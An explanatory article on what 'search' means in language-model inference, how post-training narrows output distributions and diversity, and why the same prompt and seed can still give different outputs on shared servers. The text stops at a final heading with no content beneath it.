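# Search and learned distributions in language model inference

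## Language model generation and the meaning of search

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and mathematical reasoning systems all produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. The output depends on both the probabilities, which the network learned in training, and the procedure that turns them into text. The simplest procedure chooses each piece according to the probabilities and returns the first text it completes. More elaborate procedures generate many attempts, score them and discard most of them, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by search.

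Researchers disagree about how much of a model's performance comes from search and how much from the learned probabilities alone, and part of the disagreement is over what "search" means. In December 2024 the debate focused on OpenAI's o1 and o3, two models that write out long stretches of working before they answer. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the organisation behind a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o3's core mechanism as a search through possible lines of reasoning, presumably with another model grading them, but labelled this as speculation. The same month, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argued that o1 writes one long line of text when used, without exploring a tree of alternatives, and that all the "search" happens during training.

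ARC Prize's figures show how easily the two sides can end up discussing different things. The organisation ran o3 on 100 puzzles, and it scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The larger run therefore made more attempts of the same average length, and some rule had to reduce the 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to the answer that counted. If that rule graded the attempts, the run as a whole was a search, even if the model wrote each attempt as plain text from left to right.

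Writers still disagree about what happens within a single attempt, though the two descriptions below can fit the same computation. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, use "in-context search" to mean a model generating, criticising and revising its solutions within one long text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that such a reasoning trace is still a token sequence, and that differences between traces may reflect only random sampling over a longer chain.

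### One token at a time

A model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Its weights are the numbers that training has set. In one forward pass, the network pushes the tokens of the context through its layers and ends with a raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

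Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-service model chooses among only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Each probability depends on all four logits because the sum includes all four exponentials.

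A decoding rule, separate from the network, then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here the order lookup. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick the denial about one time in fifty. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again. Inference is the use of a trained model, as here, with its weights fixed.

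Repeating the step gives a probability for an entire answer. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of tokens y_1 to y_T. The product rule of probability then says:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t-1}), with t running from 1 to T

If a model gives the three successive tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.27. The model therefore defines a distribution over every possible answer, although there are far too many for any program to list. Ordinary sampling draws one answer from that distribution without comparing it with any other.

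Wolf and colleagues apply the same multiplication to steps of reasoning. If each step is correct with probability at most p, then all n steps are correct with probability at most pⁿ. At 90% per step, a twenty-step solution is right about 12% of the time, which is a reason to sample again or return to the step that failed.

### Training and scorers

Pretraining produces a base model by setting the network's weights so that it predicts text. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, write the objective as the average of −Σ log p(y_{t+1} | y_1..y_t) over the training text. Training lowers this quantity by making the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Xiang and colleagues also observe that textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts that led to them, so this training text contains the results of a search but little of the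 search itself.

Post-training then changes which outputs are likely, using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the form that matters most for reasoning. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes it using DeepSeek R1 as an example. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each consisting of intermediate text followed by an answer. An external program checks the answers, and a weight update then makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Because the reward depends on the answer, the process does not guarantee that the intermediate text is sound.

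Grading outputs, during training or afterwards, requires a scorer. The one that needs the least extra computation is the model's own probability for a sequence, which is the product of the conditional probabilities the model assigns to each token. A reward model is a separate network trained to grade outputs. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score the reasoning steps and so can flag a bad attempt before it is complete. A verifier, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem, checks whether an output is correct.

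Many authors use "verifier" more broadly than that. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes second language models and sets of rules of thumb. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a verifier as anything that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A stepwise version multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct given that the earlier steps were. This formula has the same form as the product rule, but its factors measure correctness, while the language model's factors measure likelihood. A wrong step can be very likely under the model, and in that case a verifier can help if it is good at judging correctness. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish programmatic checks from learned evaluators because learned evaluators are only proxies, and picking the top candidate from a large pool can favour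 whatever the proxy gets wrong.

### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

A number puzzle illustrates the difference between recalling and searching. The player must reach 24 by combining four numbers through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the puzzle to test language models, and one of its examples has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The first step, 13 − 9 = 4, leaves 4, 4 and 10. The second, 10 − 4 = 6, leaves 4 and 6, and the last is 4 × 6 = 24.

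A model can solve this puzzle by recalling the answer. Puzzles of this sort circulate on the web (Yao and colleagues took 1,362 of them from a single site), and if the training text contained this one with its solution, the weights may make that expression the most likely continuation of the prompt. A model trained on many solved games could also have learned to look for differences that multiply to 24, and so write the right expression on the first attempt without having memorized the answer, even for numbers that weren't in its training text.

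The other way is to try combinations. There are six pairs to start with, and each yields up to six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. That makes 36 possible first moves. The three remaining numbers allow 18 second moves, and the last two allow 6, so there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete lines of play. A program can check them all almost instantly.

A search can also skip lines of play that cannot succeed. For example, if the first move is 4 + 9 = 13, the remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A scorer that detects this can drop the move and the 108 lines of play that begin with it. A person working on paper does something similar but less systematic, using a rough sense of which remaining numbers look promising.

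The finished line, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), looks the same however the model produced it. So does the three-step working, which the model could have memorized, reached on a lucky first try, or kept after discarding a thousand other attempts. A correct answer with tidy working is therefore very little evidence of whether the model searched, and to tell, one has to know about the process that produced it.

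### Generate and test

The ordinary sense of "search" in artificial intelligence goes back to the field's founders. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that to solve it is to generate something that passes the test. This is difficult because knowing how to recognise a solution doesn't tell anyone how to build one. In chess, they noted, it is easy to test for checkmate and to generate legal moves, but there is no generator of winning moves.

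Moves take place in what Newell and Simon call the problem space, a set of structures that represent the starting situation, the goal and everything between. In the puzzle, a situation is the list of numbers still on the table, and a move merges two of them. If every situation allows B moves and a solution lies D moves deep, the tree of possibilities grows as B to the power D and soon becomes too large for any computer to search in full. *Heuristic search* therefore uses rules of thumb to choose where to go next. Best-first search, for example, always continues from the situation that appears closest to the goal.

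Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis holds that intelligent systems solve problems by generating and progressively modifying structures until one is a solution. Chess programs of the time might grow a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute the difference to stored knowledge, on the order of 50,000 familiar patterns that suggest good moves on sight. Because recognizing patterns can substitute for search, they do not equate more search with more intelligence. They also argue that a generator and a test are enough to explain discovery, which Plato had explained as the recollection of things known in a previous life.

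Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude solver would guess numbers and substitute them. A better one subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides. It never tries a wrong step because its generator already incorporates part of the test. Kambhampati and colleagues describe post-training in almost the same terms, as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's weights. They cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence is shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generator.

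The algebra example also shows that the 1976 wording is too broad for language models. Newell and Simon count the example as search, though they consider it unusual and even "pathological" because its tree has exactly one branch at every point. On that reading, any text written from left to right would count as search, because each new token modifies the structure before it, and the term would no longer distinguish one way of generating such text from another.

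A narrower definition keeps the lecture's generator and test but also requires alternatives. A procedure is a search if it generates several candidates, something scores them, and the scores decide which candidates the procedure keeps, extends or returns. All three conditions are necessary. A model that writes a single expression for the puzzle and passes it to a checker has a score but no alternatives. If it writes ten expressions and the program shows all ten to the user, there are alternatives but no scores. If the program grades all ten but always returns the first, there are alternatives and scores, but the scores don't decide what it returns.

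Greedy decoding does not count as search under this test, though it seems to meet all three conditions. At every step the network scores the entire vocabulary and the procedure picks the token with the highest score, and the software company Hugging Face calls the method "greedy search" in its documentation. However, a candidate here must be a piece of output that the procedure holds and might drop in favour of another, so entries in a table of next-token probabilities don't qualify. Greedy decoding holds only one partial answer at a time, never produces a second to compare with it, and never returns to a token it passed over. This definition of a candidate is a convention, and others could draw the line elsewhere, but without it every output of every language model would count as the result of a search.

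In adaptive search, earlier scores also affect which candidates the procedure generates next. Drawing 100 expressions for the puzzle and returning one that passes the check is search, but it isn't adaptive, because every draw comes from the same distribution regardless of earlier scores. If the procedure stops at the first success, the scores determine how many candidates it draws but still don't affect the distribution. A procedure that drops 4 + 9 because of a low score and then extends only 13 − 9 is adaptive.

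Hariri and colleagues sort methods along similar lines. A method may extend one trajectory, complete many candidates and reduce them to one output, or score unfinished candidates and shift computation to the promising ones. A method that extends one trajectory has no other candidate to switch to, and they note that it can then recover from an early mistake only by revising along the same path. Choosing among completed candidates by score passes the basic test, and reallocating computation among unfinished ones is adaptive.

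### Direct and amortised optimisation

Machine learning has another way of drawing the line, which comes from the literature on Bayesian inference and concerns when the work takes place. Direct optimisation computes a solution for the case at hand, at the moment it comes up. If R(s, x) measures how good solution s is for problem x, a direct optimiser looks for

s*(x) = argmax_s R(s, x)

and starts afresh for every x. Amortised optimisation does the costly part in advance. It takes a collection of problems with good solutions and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so that f maps one to the other:

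φ* = argmin_φ E[ L(s*, f_φ(x)) ]

where L measures how far the function's output falls from the known solution s*. A new problem then needs only an evaluation of f. The name comes from accounting: a large initial cost spreads over many cheap uses.

For the puzzle, the program that runs through 3,888 lines is a direct optimiser, and a network trained on thousands of solved games is an amortised one. The program can handle any four numbers, and only the size of the tree limits it. The network answers immediately, but its reliability on a new puzzle depends on how well its training generalises. More computing time usually helps a direct method find better solutions to the problem at hand, while an amortised method gains more from better training.

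The same reward model can be used for direct optimisation or for training. Using it to pick the best of a hundred samples is direct optimisation, which has to be repeated for every question. If it is instead used to train the language model until a single sample tends to score well, most of the computation happens before the first question. Hybrids such as the game-playing system AlphaZero combine a learned function with a search that uses it.

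The distinction between direct and amortised procedures only partly overlaps with the three-part test. Rearranging AX + B = CX + D is direct because the work is done when the problem is given, but it involves no competing candidates. Newell and Simon similarly note that linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can take a great deal of computation without ever branching. Sampling a hundred answers from a language model and checking them is a direct procedure that uses an amortised one to generate each candidate.

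"Search" is often used more loosely. In the broadest usage, it covers any selection from a large space, so even a single sampled answer counts because it is one of an astronomical number of possible sequences. Interconnects describes reinforcement learning as a search for higher reward. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies "active search" to majority voting and to picking the best of several samples. Both methods also meet the three-part test, with agreement among the answers serving as the score in a vote. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving "search" for branching and pruning over partial states and classifying repeated sampling separately, which nearly limits the term to the adaptive grade.

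| Procedure | Any selection from a large space | When the optimisation happens | Three-part test | Adaptive grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled or greedy answer | Search | In advance (amortised) | No | No |
| Solving a linear equation by rearrangement | Search, with one branch | On the spot (direct) | No | No |
| Best of 100 samples, chosen by a verifier | Search | On the spot, over amortised proposals | Yes | No |
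| Tree search that scores partial answers | Search | On the spot, over amortised proposals | Yes | Yes |
| One long trace that tries, rejects and retries | Search | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The widest definition gives the same verdict in every row, so it cannot distinguish the cases. The definitions alone do not settle the last row. A trace on the puzzle might begin with 4 + 9, remark that the remaining 10, 13 and 13 lead nowhere, and go on to 13 − 9. This text contains candidates, a score and a change of course. It would be an adaptive search if the remark about the dead end caused the change in the next attempt. If the model would have written 13 − 9 anyway, the trace only resembles an adaptive search.

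## How training narrows the space of likely sequences

The number puzzle has only 3,888 lines of play, but ordinary text has far more possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 options for the first token, 50,000 for the second and so on, and Hydari and Iqbal give the resulting number of 20-token sequences, each roughly as long as a sentence:

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

No computer could list every possible 20-token sequence. A language model instead generates one sequence a token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it computes a million probabilities over 20 forward passes to produce one sequence. The weights also determine the probability of every other sequence, but ordinary generation does not compute those probabilities.

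Nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, and a trained model gives them almost no probability. A more useful count includes only the sequences that hold a meaningful share of the probability, and training changes that count. A search can choose only among the candidates its generator produces, so training also affects what the search can find.

### Entropy and the branching factor

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For next-token probabilities p_i it is

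H = −Σ p_i log p_i

using natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. Taking exp(H) converts it into an effective number of options, meaning the number of faces on a fair die that would be equally hard to predict. The customer-service model from earlier gave its four options probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The entropy is about 0.96 and exp(0.96) is about 2.6, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it had 2.6 equally likely options.

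The same formula works for whole sequences. If H is now the entropy of the distribution over sequences of N tokens, exp(H) is the effective number of sequences. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert this total into an average per step, which they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

A regular tree with B branches at each node and N levels has B^N leaves, which equals exp(H). Newell and Simon's tree grows the same way, but their B counts every available move, while this B gives less weight to tokens the model is unlikely to choose.

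Small differences in the branching factor B compound over a sequence. Twenty tokens give about 3.8 × 10^21 effective sequences at B = 12, but only about 38 at B = 1.2. Yang and colleagues report values of roughly 12 for base models and 1.2 for the same models after post-training. They describe these values as measurements at the opening positions of an output in their abstract, but as averages in an appendix. B usually changes as the text continues, so the two totals only illustrate the scale.

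A model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a branching factor of 50,000 at each step. The base model's branching factor of 12 is about 4,000 times smaller, and post-training reduces it another tenfold. Pretraining therefore seems to narrow the space much more than post-training does. This comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues' sampling settings had already dropped the least likely tokens, which made the base model look somewhat narrower than it is.

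B is an average, so two models can have the same B but differently shaped trees. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token sequences. One model has two equally likely options at each step. Another has four equally likely first tokens, each of which completely determines the second. Both have four equally likely sequences and a branching factor of 2, but a procedure that branches after the first token would find two possible continuations in the first model and only one in the second.

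### Soft and hard restriction

Training narrows the distribution without ruling out any sequence. Exponentials are always positive, so softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context. Every sequence therefore has a positive probability too, unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Training can lower a sequence's probability from one in ten to one in a billion, and the probability it loses moves to other sequences.

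A sampler that draws a hundred answers will almost certainly not produce a sequence with a one-in-a-billion chance. The restriction is still soft, because a different prompt, further training or a different temperature can make the sequence likely again. Temperature is a setting T by which the program divides the logits before applying softmax. In the customer-service example, the probability of denying the request is 0.019 at T = 1, 0.079 at T = 2 and about 0.001 at T = 0.5.

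Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive when a reward narrows the distribution. Suppose an update raises the logit of token k by a small amount ε. Its probability goes up by ε·p_k(1 − p_k), and every other token loses the same fraction of its own probability. To a first approximation, the entropy changes by

ΔH = −ε · p_k (H + log p_k)

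This is negative when p_k is greater than exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of options. In the customer-service example, the threshold is about 0.38. Adding 1 to the order lookup's logit (probability 0.637) cuts the effective number of options from 2.6 to 1.8, while adding 1 to the escalation's logit (probability 0.202) increases it to about 2.8.

Rewarding a token narrows the distribution if the token was already likely and widens it if the token was unlikely. Actual training updates are more complicated because they adjust all the logits at once. Wang and colleagues extend the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects on entropy cancel on average over the tokens the model samples. A reward unrelated to how likely the tokens were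 would therefore leave entropy roughly unchanged. On this account, the steep falls in entropy that many researchers have seen come from consistently rewarding safe, high-probability answers.

Decoding rules can impose a hard restriction by setting the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. With k = 2, the customer-service model could only look up the order (now 0.76) or escalate (0.24). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three of the four options, since the first two add up to only 0.839, and the model can no longer produce the denial.

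Grammar constraints also set probabilities to zero, but to enforce a format, such as that of a programming language or a data file. A program tracks which tokens could legally come next and blocks the rest. A grammar for the number puzzle could allow only digits, operators and brackets in a valid arrangement, so the output would always be a well-formed expression, though it might not make 24.

The two kinds of restriction can also combine. If training raises one token's probability above 0.9, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes all the others, so sampling at that step is the same as greedy decoding. Neither greedy decoding nor these restrictions, alone or combined, count as search under the three-part test.

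### The branching factor before and after alignment

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, comparing base models with "aligned" versions post-trained on demonstrations and human preferences. The models ranged from 8 to 70 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), writing that had to avoid banned words, news articles, short stories, and continuations of random strings. For each prompt, they drew 50 outputs at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 and computed the entropy of the truncated distribution.

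Yang and colleagues estimated entropy from samples because calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible sequence. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and averaged the results. For long outputs, they used the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model chose, which takes less computation. At each step, the negative log-probability differs from the entropy by a random error whose expected value is zero, whatever tokens came before. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their average over N tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In their tests, the estimate became usable within about 20 tokens. A finite sample still misses rare continuations, so they advise treating the absolute values as lower bounds and relying more on the ratios between a base model and its aligned version.

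The aligned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models, and the gap reached about tenfold at the start of outputs. Post-training affected the Llama models' branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. It also lowered the branching factor of Qwen3-4B and, to a lesser extent, OLMo-2, an open model family.

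This narrowing makes the choice of decoding settings matter less. On 200 science and mathematics questions, the Llama-3 70B base model scored 78.0% at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, but only 63.5% at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The aligned version's score fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The base model did about as well as the aligned one with the cautious settings, so a restriction applied during decoding can sometimes replace one learned in post-training. With the smaller Llama-3.1 8B models, however, the base model scored 54% and the aligned model 63% even with the cautious settings. The aligned 8B model also lost about 20% of its score under the looser settings, although Yang and colleagues describe the loss for aligned models as typically under 10%.

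The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on, in both base and aligned models. This happened even with the random strings, which have no topic or plot to make later text more predictable. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own output, and that alignment affects how low the branching factor starts and how fast it drops. Surprising information had a similar effect to the random tokens. In a prompt about a warehouse robot, for example, the next step tended to be less predictable after a report that a cart was blocking the planned corridor than after a report of normal progress.

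Other work has found the opposite trend. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that entropy per word rises as generation continues, with examples from GPT-2 and an older kind of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes the rise to errors that accumulate as a model takes its own slightly wrong text as input and drifts further from its training text. Top-p sampling may explain part of the disagreement, since it removes many of the unlikely tokens that would start such a drift. The models and prompts also differ. The evidence for declining entropy is therefore stronger for recent models under truncated sampling than for language models in general.

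Yang and colleagues then asked whether post-training creates narrow paths or directs the model to paths that already exist. They had the Llama-3 70B base model write answers, and whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3 8B aligned model supplied one word. Most of these "nudges" came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on a set of general instructions, and more slowly on the exam questions. The researchers infer that the base model already contained narrow continuations, and that post-training mostly makes it choose the openings, such as "Sure", that lead to them. The experiment shows that a base model can follow a narrow path once a post-trained model has picked the opening, but it doesn't show that post-training changes only the opening.

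### Where post-training loses diversity

A low branching factor means a model's tokens are predictable, but two answers can use different words and still say the same thing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured differences in meaning instead. They studied the 7-billion-weight models of Olmo 3, an open family with published versions from every stage of training. On 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value, they drew 16 outputs per prompt. They used a separate network to turn each output into a vector representing its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between vectors. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

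Olmo 3 has two main lines of post-training, Think and Instruct. Both start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

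| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference at the first stage to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% loss of diversity is the net result of a large drop and then a partial recovery. The two lines also ended up with similar diversity, so the choice of data seems to have affected when they lost diversity more than how much they had left at the end.

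A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the training data. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, games simple enough for a program to find every optimal move. The training sets had the same positions and number of examples, but some gave one optimal move for each position and others gave all of them. Training on single moves reduced the variety of the model's play more than its gain in accuracy required. Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more of that variety.

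The stage that reduces diversity most also varies between models. Yang and colleagues found that, in story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor more than DPO did in the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights (42% against 21%), but less in the one with 13 billion (15% against 26%). When Olmo's developers applied reinforcement learning alone to the base model, it kept 93% of its diversity on average, so the entropy loss that Wang and colleagues explain had little effect on the variety of final answers. This result doesn't establish whether such training also changes which problems a model can solve.

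Some of the diversity lost in training consists of wrong answers. A model that answers a sum in eight different ways, seven of them wrong, becomes less diverse when it learns to get the sum right. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring diversity again among only the correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity falls there too, the model's correct answers have become less varied. They attribute 83% of the loss to this kind of narrowing on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, and 57–64% on mathematics. The figure is under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where almost all of the loss came from removing wrong programs. For MBPP, another programming set, they state 38%, but the diversity values they list for the base and final models imply over 60%. The share for code is therefore uncertain, and it clearly depends on the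 task.

### Whether the narrowing can be undone

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning format was reducing diversity. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so the models answered directly. Accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, by about 32 percentage points on HumanEval, while diversity on most tasks stayed near its reduced level. On grade-school mathematics, diversity rose only from 0.051 to 0.052, compared with 0.172 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changing the format at inference cannot reverse it.

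The paper's own results contradict the claim that diversity recovered on no task. On TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 when it answered without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got worse. The share of TL;DR outputs that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the regained diversity probably came from bad summarising. Even so, the format clearly affects how diverse the summaries are.

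Sha and colleagues found that format also affects variety. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3-8B's choice of move less varied in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making it more accurate. In the other three, its play was already almost fixed. The two studies measure different things, since a board game can offer several equally good moves while a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer. Reasoning can evidently narrow some choices further, even where post-training accounts for most of the overall loss of variety.

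Karouzos and colleagues' claim that the narrowing is in the weights and Yang and colleagues' view that the narrow paths were already in the base model can both be true. Suppose a base model begins 10% of its answers with a helpful opening that leads to two equally likely continuations, and the other 90% with openings that lead to a thousand equally likely continuations in total. The effective number of answers is about 740. If post-training raises the share of the helpful opening to 99% and changes nothing else, that number falls to between two and three. The weights have changed, but each opening still leads to the same continuations as before.

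Post-training must have changed how the aligned models in Yang and colleagues' random-token experiment continue a text, as well as how they begin one. The experiment gave base and aligned models the same kind of unfamiliar text to continue. If post-training had changed only how the models begin, this should have made the aligned models as varied as their base models. The branching factor rose in both, but the aligned models stayed well below their base models and narrowed again faster. This experiment comes closer to a full test than leaving out the reasoning, which removes only one part of the format and lets the model choose the first words of its answer. The base models may still have supplied many of the continuations that the aligned models produce.

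## Why the same model, prompt and seed give the same output

Training shapes the next-token probabilities, but a program still has to use them to choose one token at every step. If it uses random numbers to choose, two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts. This variety comes from the random numbers, though it can look as if the model were trying out different answers. Under controlled conditions, the process is exactly repeatable.

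### One random draw

Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling a token as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The program lays these probabilities end to end, so the first token occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.10, the second from 0.10 to 0.30, the third from 0.30 to 0.60 and the fourth from 0.60 to 1. It then draws a random number u and returns the token whose stretch contains it. If u is 0.45, it returns the third token. In symbols, the program computes the running totals F_i = p_1 + ... + p_i and picks the smallest i for which F_i > u.

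The number u comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by its internal state. Each draw advances that state. A seed is a number that sets the starting state, so a generator started twice from the same seed produces the same series of draws.

A seed fixes the random draws, but the token each draw selects also depends on the boundaries between tokens, which move with temperature. In the customer-service example, the order lookup covers the interval from 0 to 0.637 at T = 1, but only from 0 to 0.453 at T = 2. A draw of 0.5 selects the lookup at T = 1 and the escalation at T = 2. At T = 0.1, the lookup's share is about 0.99999, so almost every draw selects it.

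Programs usually switch to greedy decoding at a temperature of zero, because they would otherwise have to divide the logits by zero. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the seed has no effect. If two tokens tie, the program typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so greedy decoding is still deterministic.

### Equal inputs, equal sequences

Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that sampling is repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same weights, tokenizer and decoding rule, and start from the same context with their random number generators in the same state, the forward pass gives both the same probabilities, because it has no random step. (Some networks use dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, but programs switch it off for inference.) The generators also produce the same draw, so both copies select the same token. Each copy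 appends that token to its context, and both generators have advanced by the same amount, so the copies again have the same context and generator state. The same reasoning applies to every later token, so the two sequences are identical.

The context in this argument is everything the network receives, which can be much more than the user typed. A service may add hidden instructions, the date, retrieved documents or the results of a database query. If any of these differ between two runs, the argument doesn't apply, even if the user sent the same message both times.

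Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, make repeatability a formal requirement for a whole serving system. Two requests with the same prompt, initial sampler state and configuration must receive bit-for-bit identical logits and tokens at every position that both runs reach. They built an inference program to meet this requirement and used proof-checking software to verify the induction over its steps. The proof assumes that the low-level arithmetic routines behave as specified, which a separate tool checks. The requirement does not cover whether the output is correct.

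### How other users' requests change an answer

Commercial services promise less reproducibility than the induction argument would allow. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and expects outputs with matching seeds and settings to be "mostly" identical. Microsoft warns that some variation is still not uncommon and that longer outputs tend to vary more. On some current models, users cannot set the decoding rule. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), sending these settings to Claude Haiku 5.5 can produce an error.

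The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which adding eight numbers with a true sum of zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

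When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) with the same inputs, all the results agreed in every bit. GPUs run many threads at once, and in some programs, mostly in training, each thread adds its contribution to a shared total whenever it finishes, so the order of addition varies unpredictably. The forward pass of a typical language model contains no such operation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the order of addition to thread scheduling, and the Thinking Machines post quotes the paper as an example of this common explanation, then argues against it.

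The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. A server processes many users' requests together because GPUs are more efficient that way. For each request, a kernel (a low-level GPU routine) adds up thousands of products. In a large batch there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the subtotals. This adds the same products in a different order, which changes the rounding.

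Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can change from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would give the same outputs. However, a user doesn't see or control the other requests, so the result looks random. No text passes from one request to another. The effect isn't specific to GPUs, since servers with other processors also change their batch sizes.

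Like batch size, the way a server processes a text can change how the additions are grouped. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can process 150 tokens all at once, or process 100 as a prompt and then generate 50 one at a time. The two routes can group the same numbers differently. Servers also store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so the grouping can also depend on whether an earlier request left results to reuse.

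### From a rounding error to a different text

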